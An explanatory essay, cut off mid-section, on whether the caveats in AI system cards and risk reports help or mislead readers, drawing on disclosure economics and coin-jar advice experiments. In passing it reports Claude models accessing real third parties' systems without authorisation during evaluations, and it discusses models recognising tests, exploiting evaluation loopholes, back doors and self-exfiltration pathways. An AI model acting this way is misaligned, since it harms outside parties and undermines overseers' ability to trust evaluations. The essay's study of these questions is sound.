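# Does disclosing the limits of AI safety evaluations help or mislead the people who rely on them?

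## What AI safety reports say about the limits of their own tests

Companies that build advanced AI models test them for dangerous abilities and tendencies before release, then publish the results and describe the tests' weaknesses. A developer might report that its model failed to break into a well-defended network, and add that the testers had only two weeks to try. Such caveats are meant to keep readers from relying too much on the result, but they may not work. Readers do not always know what to do with a warning, and people who have given one sometimes feel free to claim more than they otherwise would.

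An evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do or tends to do, used to judge the model's risks. It might measure an ability, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw, or an inclination, such as lying to a user to cover up a failed task. A safety report is any document in which a developer or an outside evaluator publishes such results and draws conclusions about risk. The best-known kind is the system card, also called a model card, which a developer publishes with a new model.

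Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, publishes system cards and Risk Reports. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a system card covers one new model and how it changes the company's overall picture of risk, while a Risk Report is published periodically and covers all the company's models. The Opus 5 card is more than 190 pages long. Anthropic's staff ran most of the evaluations in it, and outside groups ran the rest.

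Legislators weighing a new law, regulators, and firms deciding whether to give a model their customers' data can all use these cards. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, add investors and insurers, and point out that such outsiders are affected by AI systems they have little power to inspect. Journalists read the cards, or at least the summaries, and most of the public hears about the results through their reporting. Researchers who study advice would call the developer the advisor and everyone who relies on the card a recipient.

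### Three statements from one summary

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model states in its executive summary that "the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low", which is probably the sentence an outsider would look for first. Misalignment means, roughly, that a model acts on aims or dispositions its makers would reject.

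This rating is a judgement, not the result of a single test. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) supports it with eight numbered claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly and that severe, pervasive, unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely. The commentator Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, went through the claims one by one and pointed out that the rating covers only harm a model does on purpose, along eight listed pathways such as planting back doors in code or copying itself off the company's servers. It excludes sloppy work, honest mistakes and future models. The report covers events up to July 15, so Anthropic had to extend the rating to Opus 5.5 by comparing the new model with older ones.

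The sentence also doesn't include a number, so one reader may take "low" to mean one chance in ten thousand and another one in fifty. Anthropic rated alignment risk "very low" in the Opus 5 card in July, then "low" in the August Risk Report. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, attributes the change to the company's increased uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. As Mowshowitz relays the argument, the first six claims led to "very low", and Anthropic chose the worse rating out of caution. Mowshowitz adds that the eighth claim, which puts the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment at "low", would have ruled out a better overall rating anyway. "Low" therefore reflects both an estimate of the risk and the company's doubt about that estimate, and readers can't separate the two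 from the summary alone.

The second statement is about hacking: "We see no indication that it can develop novel offensive capabilities." Anthropic is reporting that a search found nothing, and how reassuring that is depends on where the testers looked and how hard. The same applies to the nearby remark that the company has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. A jailbreak is a technique for getting a model past its safeguards.

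A company can truthfully report the incidents it found and still undercount them because its search was incomplete. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) concerns cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real third parties' systems during evaluations. Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts, found three incidents and disclosed them on July 30. In August, while gathering material for an outside evaluator, staff came across a set of transcripts that the scan had missed and found a fourth incident in it. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

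The third statement reads as an aside. After concluding that Opus 5.5 is far from able to replace its research staff, Anthropic adds that external testing "produced findings consistent with this determination". One of the external testers was METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. In its own summary, METR (2026) calls the work preliminary and reports having ten business days of access and five tasks for testing the model's capabilities. It also says it did not set out to check compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies and did not assess whether the model has particular alignment properties.

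In the system card, though, the line about external testing comes immediately before the line about misalignment risk. Anthropic's launch page, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), names the outside testers and in the next sentence reports the model's record score on the company's automated behavioural audit, an in-house alignment test. *Anthropic Unveils Claude Opus 5.5, Says Delivers Performance Comparable To Fable 5.1* (2026), a Reuters story in the Deccan Chronicle, said in its summary line that independent safety research groups had tested the model before launch. All of these sentences are accurate, but a hurried reader could still conclude that METR had vouched for the model's alignment, which METR took care not to do.

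### The kinds of caveat

A caveat is a statement in a report that one of its results is uncertain, incomplete or easy to misread. Caveats differ in what they imply about the direction of the error, which readers need to know to adjust for it.

Evaluators try to bring out a model's best performance, which is called elicitation. If they do this poorly or their tools break, the score shows only the minimum the model can do, and the model looks safer than it is. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes an example from the card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. Teams in a biological-risk exercise ran into significant operational problems. Anthropic notes that the cause was not necessarily the model's ability but "specific product surfaces and tool use", so a better-equipped team might have got further.

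Narrow coverage usually makes a model look safer than it is, because a danger that nobody tested for does not show up in the results. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic says that for models that do not push the frontier, it may skip costly investigations such as uplift trials, which compare people who have the model's help with people who do not. It reasons that the results would be unlikely to change its assessment. That is a sensible way to spend a testing budget, provided the new model is in fact no more capable than earlier ones.

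Statistical error can raise or lower a score, but its size can be estimated. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 scored slightly below its predecessor on election integrity, but "within the margin of error", so a reader can treat the two models as tied on this measure. Unfortunately, this useful caveat applies to one of the lower-stakes results in the summary.

It is also uncertain whether a test measures real-world danger at all. OpenAI notes in the GPT-5.5 system card that, except where marked, the results come from evaluations in "an offline setting", meaning outside live use. Anthropic concedes in the Opus 5 card that it is hard to say "with full confidence" whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use a known chemical or biological weapon. No test could settle that question completely, because nobody should run the experiment that would be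 needed. Anthropic therefore treats the model as if it had the ability and applies the matching safeguards.

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, is perhaps the most awkward case of the same doubt. Anthropic uses tools that read a model's internal states to estimate how often this recognition affects behaviour. A judge scores each audit transcript from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more means that the readings link the model's sense of being tested to a concrete choice it made. 36% of the transcripts for Opus 5.5 and 43% of those for Mythos 5.2 reached that score. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) credits the company for measuring this but complains that the Mythos 5.2 card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on behaviour. The complaint seems fair, because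 a reader who learns only that awareness is common cannot tell which way to correct the audit's results. They are too flattering if the model behaves better when it suspects a test, and could be too harsh if it plays along with an obviously fake scenario.

The problem affects more than one company. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, a synthesis that more than 100 experts helped to guide, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude that reliable testing before release has become harder because models more often distinguish test settings from real deployment and more often exploit loopholes in the evaluations. Dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected until a model is in public use. Bengio, Clare and colleagues also report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices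 develop biological weapons.

Anthropic's four incidents reversed this gap. The evaluators had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet, so the supposed test environment was the real world. The models' conduct could be evidence of what they would do to real targets, or only of what they do when told that the targets are fake. The risk rating depends a good deal on which reading one chooses.

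The last kind of caveat concerns the author. A developer has a conflict of interest because a reassuring card helps sell its model, whether or not the card is accurate. Brundage and colleagues write of companies "checking their own homework", and note that public information rarely lets outsiders see whether a developer softened or withheld negative findings. Outside evaluators also have ties to developers. In a note on independence at the start of its Opus 5.5 summary, METR states that its agreement with Anthropic was unpaid, that METR wrote the first draft, that Anthropic could review and edit the text, and that METR signed off on the final version.

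### Conflicts of interest and weak evidence

METR's note on independence and its remark about five tasks appear a few lines apart, but they call for different responses. The note concerns whether METR's dealings with Anthropic gave someone a reason to slant the message, while the remark concerns the limits of the evidence. A disinterested evaluator would address the first problem, and more tasks and more time would address the second, but neither change would address both.

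The distinction matters because most of the relevant experiments test what happens when an advisor discloses a conflict of interest, while most caveats in AI safety reports disclose a weakness in the evidence. A conflict of interest biases advice in a fairly predictable direction, towards what the advisor wants people to believe, but by an unknown amount. A weakness in the evidence may have a known size, as with a margin of error, or an unknown direction, as with evaluation awareness. People could well respond sensibly to one kind of disclosure and badly to the other. The two kinds overlap, because a developer with a product to sell chooses which weaknesses to mention and how prominently.

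### What would count as helping

Calibration is the match between how confident a reader is and how strong the evidence is. Suppose the evidence in a card supports a 5% chance that a model would give serious help to a would-be poisoner. A trusting reader estimates 0.1%, while a suspicious reader who assumes that companies always lie estimates 50%. A caveat that moves the trusting reader to 3% has helped that reader, but it has misled the suspicious reader if it moves them to 70%, because they now disregard even more of what the tests soundly established. A caveat can also mislead by making readers too confident, if they take candour about small flaws as a sign that there are no large ones.

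The other measure of success is better decisions, which better beliefs don't always produce. A regulator who would step in only at an estimated risk of 1% does nothing different after raising their estimate from 0.1% to 0.5%. When an estimate does cross the threshold for action, a mistake in either direction can do harm. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, who can entrench measures that don't work if they act too early and leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data. Trusting a safety report too much makes them more likely to wait, while trusting it too little makes them more likely to act on weak grounds.

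Some caveats probably do neither good nor harm. On the launch page, Anthropic says its alignment testing "still has limits" and refers readers to the system card for details. On its own, the phrase is close to boilerplate, because it would be the same whatever the result and gives no indication of how much the limits matter. Even a caveat this brief can be lost before it reaches the public. The one-line description of Franzen's (2026) article, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*, gives business readers the model's results on the roughly 2,000-scenario behavioural audit and attributes them to Anthropic, but mentions no limits.

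Disclosure can change what the author claims as well as what the reader believes. An evaluator who has to write down that a test lasted ten days may run it for longer or tone down the conclusion. Anthropic's move from "very low" to "low" may be an example of toning down, although outsiders cannot know whether the prospect of publication influenced it. Disclosure may also lead authors to exaggerate. In an experiment with a jar of coins, advisors who had to reveal a conflict of interest exaggerated more than advisors who did not. If developers respond in the same way, a reader who trusts a claim less because of its caveats may still end up too confident, because the claim was stronger to begin with.

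## What theory predicts when a report discloses its weaknesses

Suppose a regulator thinks, before opening a system card, that there is a 20% chance the new model is dangerous. The developer has run one test. Every safe model passes it, so it never raises a false alarm. It catches a share *s* of dangerous models, and the other dangerous models pass along with the safe ones. The new model passes. Bayes' rule, the standard way of revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance that the model is dangerous anyway, where *p* is the chance before the test:

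$$P(\text{dangerous} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s) + 1 - p}$$

Suppose 200 of 1,000 models are dangerous. If the test catches 90% of the dangerous ones, 20 pass along with the 800 safe ones, so a model that passes has a 20 in 820 chance of being dangerous, or 2.4%. Now suppose the evaluators disclose on the card that they had little time for elicitation and that the test probably catches only half of dangerous models. Then 100 dangerous models pass, and the chance is 100 in 900, or 11.1%. The caveat more than quadruples the regulator's estimate, but the estimate is still well below the 20% of all models that are dangerous, because even a weak test provides some evidence.

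Most caveats don't include numbers. A reader who learns only that elicitation may have been incomplete has to guess *s*. They might consider 0.9 and 0.5 equally likely, which gives a risk of 7.0%. That is nearly three times too high if the test was good, and well short of 11.1% if it wasn't. A reader who suspects that the test might have caught nothing has to allow for any risk up to 20%. A regulator who would step in at a risk of 5% needs to know whether *s* is above or below about 0.79, and a caveat without numbers gives them very little basis for judging that.

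A caveat without numbers can still be informative if readers know when the developer would have left it out. Suppose again that a reader thinks the test is equally likely to be weak or strong. If developers put the same caveat in every card, the reader learns nothing from it about the test's strength, even if it is true, and the estimate stays at 7.0%. If they include it for every weak test but only a quarter of strong ones, a reader who sees it should be 80% confident that the test was weak, and the estimate rises to 9.5%.

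An honest caveat can't leave an ideal reader worse off on average, because they can give it exactly the weight it deserves, including none. Real readers are less reliable, and some policymakers neglect even error bars. But disclosure can go wrong even when readers reason perfectly, because a report's author chooses what to test, what to claim and what to leave out. Economists have studied these choices with models in which the author and the reader each anticipate what the other will do.

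### When the developer designs the test

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) models a report whose author can choose only how to design the investigation. In its example, a prosecutor wants every defendant convicted, and a judge wants to convict only the guilty. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate but must report the result truthfully, and the judge knows how the investigation works. Out of 100 defendants, the prosecutor's best design flags all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. A flagged defendant is then equally likely to be guilty or innocent, which is just enough for this judge to convict. The judge therefore convicts 60% of defendants while knowing that only 30% are guilty.

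The same thing can happen with AI tests. Suppose a regulator approves any model whose risk is 10% or less. With a perfect test, it would approve only the 800 safe models from the earlier example of 1,000. If the developer instead builds a test that catches only about 56% of dangerous models, around 89 dangerous models also pass. A model that passes then has about a 10% risk, so the regulator approves all 889. Full disclosure would make the regulator's beliefs accurate, but the test would still be poor. Such a regulator needs the power to demand a better one.

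The model assumes that the developer fixes the test design in advance and publishes the results, whatever they are. A developer that can rerun a test, or drop one with an awkward result, has more freedom to choose what it reports than the prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example.

### When readers have to take the author's word

Much of a safety report is judgement that outsiders can't check, such as the statement that a risk is "low". Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, asked how much an interested party can convey through such claims. In their model, a sender with private information sends a message, and a receiver then takes an action that affects them both. Sending the message doesn't itself change either side's payoff, and nobody can verify it, which is why economists call it cheap talk. The receiver knows exactly how the sender's interests differ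 from their own, and both sides reason correctly about each other.

Dean (2017) works through a version with simple numbers in the lecture slides *Cheap Talk*, and it carries over to safety reports. Suppose a model's true danger is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. The reader wants precautions that match the danger, and the developer wants precautions 0.1 lower. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between the precautions taken and the ones it wanted.

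Exact reporting fails because the developer has an incentive to understate the danger. If the reader took the developer's figures at face value, a developer facing a danger of 0.5 would report 0.4. If the reader learned to add 0.1 back, the developer would report 0.3, and so on without end. Advisors in experiments also engage in this kind of strategic exaggeration, although moral licensing may partly explain why.

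The reader can still believe a coarser message. Suppose the developer says "low" when the danger is below 0.7 and "high" when it is above. "Low" then covers more than two thirds of the scale. The reader knows this and takes precautions of 0.35 after "low" and 0.85 after "high". A developer facing a danger of exactly 0.7 would like precautions of 0.6, which is halfway between the two, so it has no reason to move the boundary.

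The number of usable grades depends on how far apart the two sides' interests are. By Dean's formulas, a gap of 0.01 allows up to seven grades, 0.05 up to three and 0.1 up to two. At 0.25 or more, the developer's words carry no information. Dean points out that the words are arbitrary and that the players could use the names of football teams instead. The sender babbling and the receiver ignoring it is also always an equilibrium, meaning that neither side gains by changing its strategy alone.

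In this model, the conflict of interest doesn't mislead the reader, whose estimate is right on average, but it makes that estimate less precise. With a gap of 0.1, the reader's average squared error is 0.031, compared with 0.083 if the developer said nothing and zero if it were fully honest. The reader already knows about the conflict, so disclosing it would not recover the lost detail. Disclosing a conflict can correct misplaced trust, but it doesn't remove the developer's reason to shade its claims.

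People behave roughly as the model predicts. In *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, Cai and Wang (2006) ran the game in a laboratory and found that senders conveyed less as their interests diverged from the receivers', and that average earnings were close to those predicted for the most informative equilibrium. But senders revealed more of the truth than the theory predicts. This is mildly encouraging, although laboratory players have much less at stake than a company launching a product.

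### When disclosing a conflict makes advice less informative

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the receiver knows the sender's bias. Li and Madarász (2008), in *When mandatory disclosure hurts*, studied an expert whose bias the decision maker doesn't know. They compared requiring the expert to reveal the bias with having no such rule, where the expert can only hint at it through cheap talk. In many of their scenarios, both the expert and the decision maker did better without the rule.

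A small example in the same set-up shows how this can happen. The reader receives an unsigned risk assessment, which is equally likely to come from a developer who wants precautions 0.25 lower than the reader does or from a campaigner who wants them 0.25 higher. If the reader knew which of them had written it, neither could convey anything, because messages become uninformative when the author's preference is known to differ from the reader's by 0.25. With the source hidden, the author can convey information by saying "low" or "high". The developer says "low" when the danger is below 0.75, and the campaigner says it only when the danger is below 0.25. The reader responds to "low" with precautions of about 0.31 and to "high" with about 0.69. The reader can now learn from "low" because a campaigner might have said it, and the developer benefits from that credibility. The reader's average squared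 error falls from 0.083 to 0.048, and both kinds of author are better off too.

This result probably matters little for system cards, because everybody already knows that the company behind the card wants to sell the model. It matters more for outside evaluators, whose ties to developers are less obvious. A note on independence like the one METR attached to its summary could in principle leave readers with less information, but only if they were already making the right allowance for every bias the evaluator might have. Readers who had assumed that outside evaluators are neutral would probably gain from the note. The result also concerns only conflicts of interest, so it gives no reason to hide other kinds of limits, such as a test having used five tasks.

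### Why silence should count as bad news

Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, notes that most theories of communication assume either that lying carries no penalty, as in Crawford and Sobel's model of cheap talk, or that lying is impossible and the author's only option is to withhold information. A real safety report falls somewhere in between, because it contains some facts that somebody could check, such as the number of days of testing, and a developer caught lying about those would be in trouble.

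Grossman (1981) analysed the second extreme in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*. A seller offers a box that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are inside and can't lie, but may be vague or say nothing. If the seller promises "at least six", a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. If the seller says nothing, the buyer concludes that the box is empty.

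Suppose developers spend up to 30 days on elicitation and readers prefer longer tests. A developer that spent 30 days will say so. Readers then know that a silent developer spent at most 29 days, so a developer that spent 29 will also say so, to keep readers from assuming it spent less. The same reasoning applies to 28 days and so on, until only a developer that did no elicitation has no reason to disclose. Economists call this unravelling. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman who can conceal data about a product but can't misreport them. The buyer responds with what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", and the salesman's best reply is to disclose everything relevant.

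For the regulator at the start of this section, extreme skepticism means treating a card that gives no information about the strength of its test as if *s* were zero. The pass is then no evidence of safety, and the estimated probability that the model is dangerous stays at 20%. If the developer admits that the test catches only half of dangerous models, the estimate falls to 11.1%. So in this theory a caveat that includes a number helps the company, which will volunteer it. Grossman asked what a law requiring disclosure would add to a law against lying, and in this model it adds nothing.

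The conclusion needs strong assumptions. Statements must be true and easy to verify, everyone must know that the author has the information, and readers must notice what is missing and assume the worst. Milgrom acknowledges that the buyer must in effect be able to verify the claim "I have reported everything I know," which outsiders can't do with a safety report. Grossman excludes information that is hard to explain, such as a doctor's contribution to ulcer research that a patient would need years of medical training to appreciate. The doctor could simply say "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world," but nobody can check that. A developer trying to explain how well its audit would catch a deceptive model has much the same difficulty.

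Grossman's solution for such cases is a warranty. Buyers may be unable to judge how well a car is built, but they can tell when it breaks down. A seller can therefore offer full cover against breakdown, and buyers will be suspicious of one who offers less. A developer could likewise accept liability for harm its model causes. That might work for ordinary failures, but the warranty would be worth little in a catastrophe, because no company could pay for the damage.

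Readers also have limited time. Milgrom considers a buyer who can absorb only a few of the seller's pieces of data. The seller then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that everything left out is no better than the worst item reported. Suppose an executive summary gives three results out of ten comparable tests, and the lowest of the three is 85 out of 100. An ideal reader would correctly infer that the other seven scores are 85 or below, but would need the full report to find out whether they are 84 or 12.

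### When the author may not know

Evaluators often don't know how good their own tests are. With evaluation awareness, for example, a developer may be unable to tell how many dangerous models would have behaved well because they recognised the test. Authors who do have bad news about their test can therefore leave it out, because readers may not be able to tell whether they withheld it or never knew.

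Suppose strong tests (*s* = 0.9) and weak ones (*s* = 0.5) are equally common, and half of developers know which kind they have. Those who know their test is strong announce it. The silent group is then made up of developers who know their test is weak and developers who don't know which kind they have. Two thirds of the tests in this group are weak, so a reader should put the risk after a pass at 8.4%. A developer who knows its test is weak would raise that figure to 11.1% by admitting it, so it stays silent. The unravelling stops partway, and in this case a law requiring disclosure would add information.

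The effect of mandatory disclosure depends on what the law requires experts to disclose. Li and Liu (2022), in *Mandatory disclosure of conflicts of interest*, found that forcing experts to reveal their bias can hurt the decision maker when the expert may be uninformed. A reader who knows that an expert wants to give a favorable impression treats silence as a sign of bad news, and overreacts if the expert was silent out of ignorance. Applied to a system card, this suggests that a reader who has just been reminded of the developer's commercial interest may mistake an unmeasured risk for a concealed one. The developer can prevent this by saying what it didn't measure, which the reader can't tell from a declared conflict of interest alone.

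### Do readers treat silence as bad news?

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested the unravelling argument in a laboratory in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*. A sender saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and could report it truthfully or stay silent. A receiver then guessed the number. The sender earned more for a higher guess, and the receiver earned more for a more accurate one. If both players reason as Grossman and Milgrom suppose, senders report every number above 1, and receivers guess 1 when the sender stays silent.

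Contrary to that prediction, senders disclosed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones. Jin and colleagues also asked players what they believed. Senders' decisions to withhold closely followed how they expected receivers to react, and those expectations were accurate on average. Without repeated feedback on their guesses, many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence.

Senders with low numbers can gain from silence even when receivers are only slightly credulous. Receivers would guess 3 if they knew nothing at all. If they lower that guess only to 2.5 when a sender is silent, senders holding a 1 or a 2 gain by saying nothing, while those with a 3 or more still report. The silent senders' numbers average 1.5 if 1s and 2s are equally common, so the receivers' guess is a full point too high.

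This changes whether a developer gains by admitting a weakness. If a card omits the strength of its test, a fully sceptical regulator still puts the chance that the model is dangerous at 20%, so the developer gains by admitting that the test catches only half of dangerous models. A regulator who assumes that the unspecified test was a good one lowers their estimate to 2.4%, and the same admission raises it to 11.1%. Readers like the second regulator would learn the most from a caveat but are also the least likely to notice that it is missing. Admitting the weakness helps these readers but hurts the developer, which is a reason to make disclosure compulsory.

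The experiment was far simpler than reading a safety report, and probably easier for the reader in two ways. First, receivers could see that the sender had stayed silent, whereas someone reading a long system card may not know which tests or details to look for. Second, feedback on AI risk is scarcer. A regulator who trusts an incomplete report usually sees nothing go wrong, either because the model is safe or because the danger hasn't appeared yet, and so has little chance to learn scepticism from experience. A VoxEU column on the experiment concluded that policymakers should help customers "to understand the sound of silence". For safety reports, one way to do that would be to require every developer to answer a fixed list of questions, such as how long the testers had and what share of dangerous models they would expect to catch, so that readers could see which answers were missing.

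## Experiments on advisors who must disclose a conflict of interest

An advisor who must answer awkward questions can still choose how strongly to word the advice. In Crawford and Sobel's model, both sides know about the conflict of interest from the start, so the model can't show what an advisor does when disclosure puts an unsuspecting recipient on guard. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested this in the coin-jar experiment mentioned earlier (*The Dirt on Coming Clean*, 2005). Disclosure led advisors to exaggerate more and recipients to make larger errors.

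### The coin jars

The participants were 147 undergraduates at Carnegie Mellon University, randomly divided into advisors and recipients. The six jars held between $10.01 and $27.06 and averaged $18.16. Advisors examined each jar closely and knew it held between $10 and $30. Each wrote down a suggested value, which the experimenter passed to a random recipient. Recipients saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and then estimated its value. All participants were anonymous.

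Recipients could earn up to $5 for an accurate estimate and got nothing if they were off by more than $5. In one group, advisors earned money on the same scale, and the form with their suggestion disclosed this. In the other two groups, advisors earned more the further the recipient overestimated, up to $5.50. In one of these groups, advisors did not disclose the conflict. In the other, a note in large bold type just below the suggestion explained how the advisor earned money.

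Advisors also recorded their own best estimate of each jar and earned a bonus if it was accurate. The gap between this private figure and the suggestion shows how much they exaggerated. Cain, in a doctoral dissertation also titled *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives the averages:

| | Aligned pay | Undisclosed conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
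| Advisor's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Recipient's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of recipient's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Recipient's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure more than doubled the exaggeration, from $3.32 above the private estimate to $7.10. (These figures leave out two suggestions by one advisor in the disclosure group, who valued one jar at a cent and another at $4,000.)

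Recipients became warier with disclosure. The average distance between the suggestion and their own estimate grew by about $2.50, from $5.17 to $7.64, but the suggestions rose by $4. The extra wariness could also be due to chance, since a difference that large would occur about 11% of the time if disclosure had no effect (p = .11). The fall in recipients' earnings narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual 5% level (p = .052), while the increase in their errors was clearly significant (p < .01).

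### Why the average improved while the errors grew

With disclosure, the recipients' average estimate rose from $16.81 to $18.14, almost exactly the true average of $18.16, although this rise could easily be chance (p = .19). A more accurate average doesn't mean that individual estimates were more accurate. If two people guess $10 and $26 for a jar holding $18, their average is right but each is off by $8. Some recipients can respond to disclosure by ignoring the advice and relying on their own brief look at the jar, while others keep trusting the advice. Estimates seemed more scattered with disclosure, though the difference in spread was not significant.

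A second complication is that people tend to underestimate the value of coins in a jar. Even the advisors with aligned pay privately estimated the average jar at $15.62. Exaggerated advice therefore partly corrected a mistake that recipients would have made anyway, which is why recipients whose advisors had an undisclosed conflict did about as well as those whose advisors had none. For the same reason, a recipient who sensibly marked down biased advice could end up with a less accurate estimate.

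To remove the effect of the general underestimation, the researchers recalculated the errors as if each jar had been worth what the advisors with aligned pay privately thought it was worth. The average error was then $3.41 with aligned pay, $4.52 with an undisclosed conflict and $6.20 with a disclosed one. By the same method, disclosure cut recipients' earnings from $1.89 to $1.42 a round (p < .05). These figures are for hypothetical jars, however. The researchers addressed the problem more convincingly by repeating the experiment with something people are better at valuing.

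### House prices and the replication

*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports a second experiment, in which 261 people estimated the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. The true average price was about $190,400. Everyone saw a photograph, a map and basic facts such as the floor area. Advisors also saw the house's tax valuation and the prices of similar homes nearby. Each advisor had the same recipient for all four houses, and advisors in the disclosure group had to write by hand that their pay depended on how high the recipient's estimate was.

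Average advice rose from $236,137 with an undisclosed conflict to $255,394 with a disclosed one (p < .05), although advisors in both groups privately valued the houses at about $203,000. This time recipients clearly discounted more when the conflict was disclosed, taking about $25,600 off the advice instead of $11,200. The larger discount moved them towards the right answer but didn't offset the higher advice. Their average estimate rose from $221,209 to $229,605, which could be chance (p = .23), and their earnings fell from $1.37 to $0.87 a round (p < .05). Recipients whose advisors had no conflict earned $1.86.

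In 2019, Sah repeated the house-price experiment of Cain and colleagues with slight changes for the recipients. Advisors again gave more biased advice when they had to disclose, but Sah found little or no evidence that disclosure made recipients' estimates higher or less accurate, or made recipients discount the advice more. Sah found that recipients earned less with disclosure only after pooling the earnings from both studies. The evidence that disclosure makes advice more biased is therefore stronger than the evidence that it harms recipients.

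Advisors also gave more biased advice when they had to disclose a conflict in a different task, the first experiment in *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014). Advisors knew that 409 of the 900 squares in a grid contained a filled dot. Recipients saw only nine squares and had to estimate the total. Advisors earned more if the recipient guessed too high. Their advice was 29 dots too high on average when the conflict stayed hidden and 92 too high when they had to disclose it. Recipients' estimates rose with the advice, from 14 dots too high to 100 too high.

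Cain warns against concluding that disclosure generally backfires, and expects it to help recipients who know how much to discount advice, such as institutional investors or managers in government agencies. An experienced AI regulator might be one of them. Most citizens and many legislators would be more like the students in the coin-jar experiment, who had one source of advice and little idea how much to discount it.

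### Two reasons to exaggerate

Cain and colleagues offer two explanations for the advisors' behaviour. The first is strategic exaggeration, in which advisors inflate their advice because they expect the recipient to discount it. An advisor who wants a recipient to value a jar at $20, and expects them to take 10% off any suggestion, will suggest about $22. If disclosure leads the advisor to expect a 30% discount, the suggestion rises to about $28.60. A recipient who takes off 30% still arrives at $20, but one who takes off only 20% arrives at almost $23, which is further from the truth even though the recipient has become more cautious.

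Moral licensing is the explanation that disclosure eases an advisor's conscience. Many advisors would like to earn more but feel uneasy about misleading someone. Once the recipient knows about the conflict, exaggerating can feel acceptable, like bluffing at poker. *A study of house prices* (2010), a news item about the research, quotes the researchers as saying that people consider manipulative advice more ethically permissible after a disclosure. That supports the explanation, but it doesn't show that people who consider such advice permissible would give it.

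Either explanation would produce the rise in advice between the two conflict groups, so Cain and colleagues examined the two mechanisms in separate studies and concluded that both can make advice more biased. They also found that showing recipients biased and unbiased advice side by side is a remedy when they discount too little. For AI, that would be a reason to print an independent evaluator's conclusion next to the developer's, provided the evaluator really is independent.

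The wider research on moral licensing, mostly about people who do something good and then behave worse, has mixed results. *A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (2015) found an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations, but effects were larger in published studies than in unpublished ones, which suggests that experiments that found no effect were less likely to be published. *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?* tried two statistical corrections for this, one of which reduced the effect to 0.18 while the other eliminated it.

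*Observation moderates the moral licensing effect* (Rotella, Jung and colleagues, 2025) may explain why the results vary so much. It combined 115 experiments on 21,770 participants and compared those in which somebody observed the participants with those in which nobody did. After correction for publication bias, the effect was 0.51 standard deviations with an observer and -0.01 without one. The data for observed participants were about nine times more likely if licensing exists than if it doesn't, and the data for unobserved participants favoured no effect by about the same factor. People seem to use a good deed mainly to justify themselves to others, and there is little sign that they also use it to justify themselves privately.

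The coin-jar study doesn't fall clearly on either side of this distinction. The advisors were anonymous, so they had no personal image to protect, but the recipient saw both the disclosure and the advice. The advisors also hadn't done anything creditable, because the experimenters had printed the warning on the form. Any licence came from the recipient having fair notice, which is slightly different from the idea in most of the 115 experiments. The meta-analysis therefore makes licensing plausible for disclosures that have an audience, but it doesn't show that licensing caused the exaggeration in the coin-jar study, much of which could have been strategic.

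A system card has an audience, so its developer is closer to the observed participants. It is less clear that either mechanism applies to the card's caveats, because these experiments disclosed a motive for slanting the advice, while most caveats disclose weak evidence. Strategic exaggeration could still occur if a developer expects a caveat about elicitation to make readers discount its conclusion, and words the conclusion more firmly to compensate. Licensing could occur if the staff who write the summary feel free to overstate the results because they have already warned readers in the body of the card. None of these experiments tested either possibility.

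### When disclosure made advice better

In the coin-jar experiment, recipients couldn't refuse to take part or punish bad advice. *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions* (Church and Kuang, 2009) reports an experiment that allowed both. It paired 202 students as investors and advisers. The adviser knew that a hidden number lay between 26 and 50, so honest advice was the midpoint, 38. Investors could keep their 100 points or bet some of them on guessing the number to within 10. The adviser earned a bonus that grew with the investor's guess, but only if the investor placed a bet.

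Some investors could also choose in advance to punish bad advice. Those who did gave up 10 points if they lost the bet, and the adviser then lost 25 points if the advice had been more than 10 away from the true number. Investors gained only satisfaction from this, so a purely selfish investor would never choose it.

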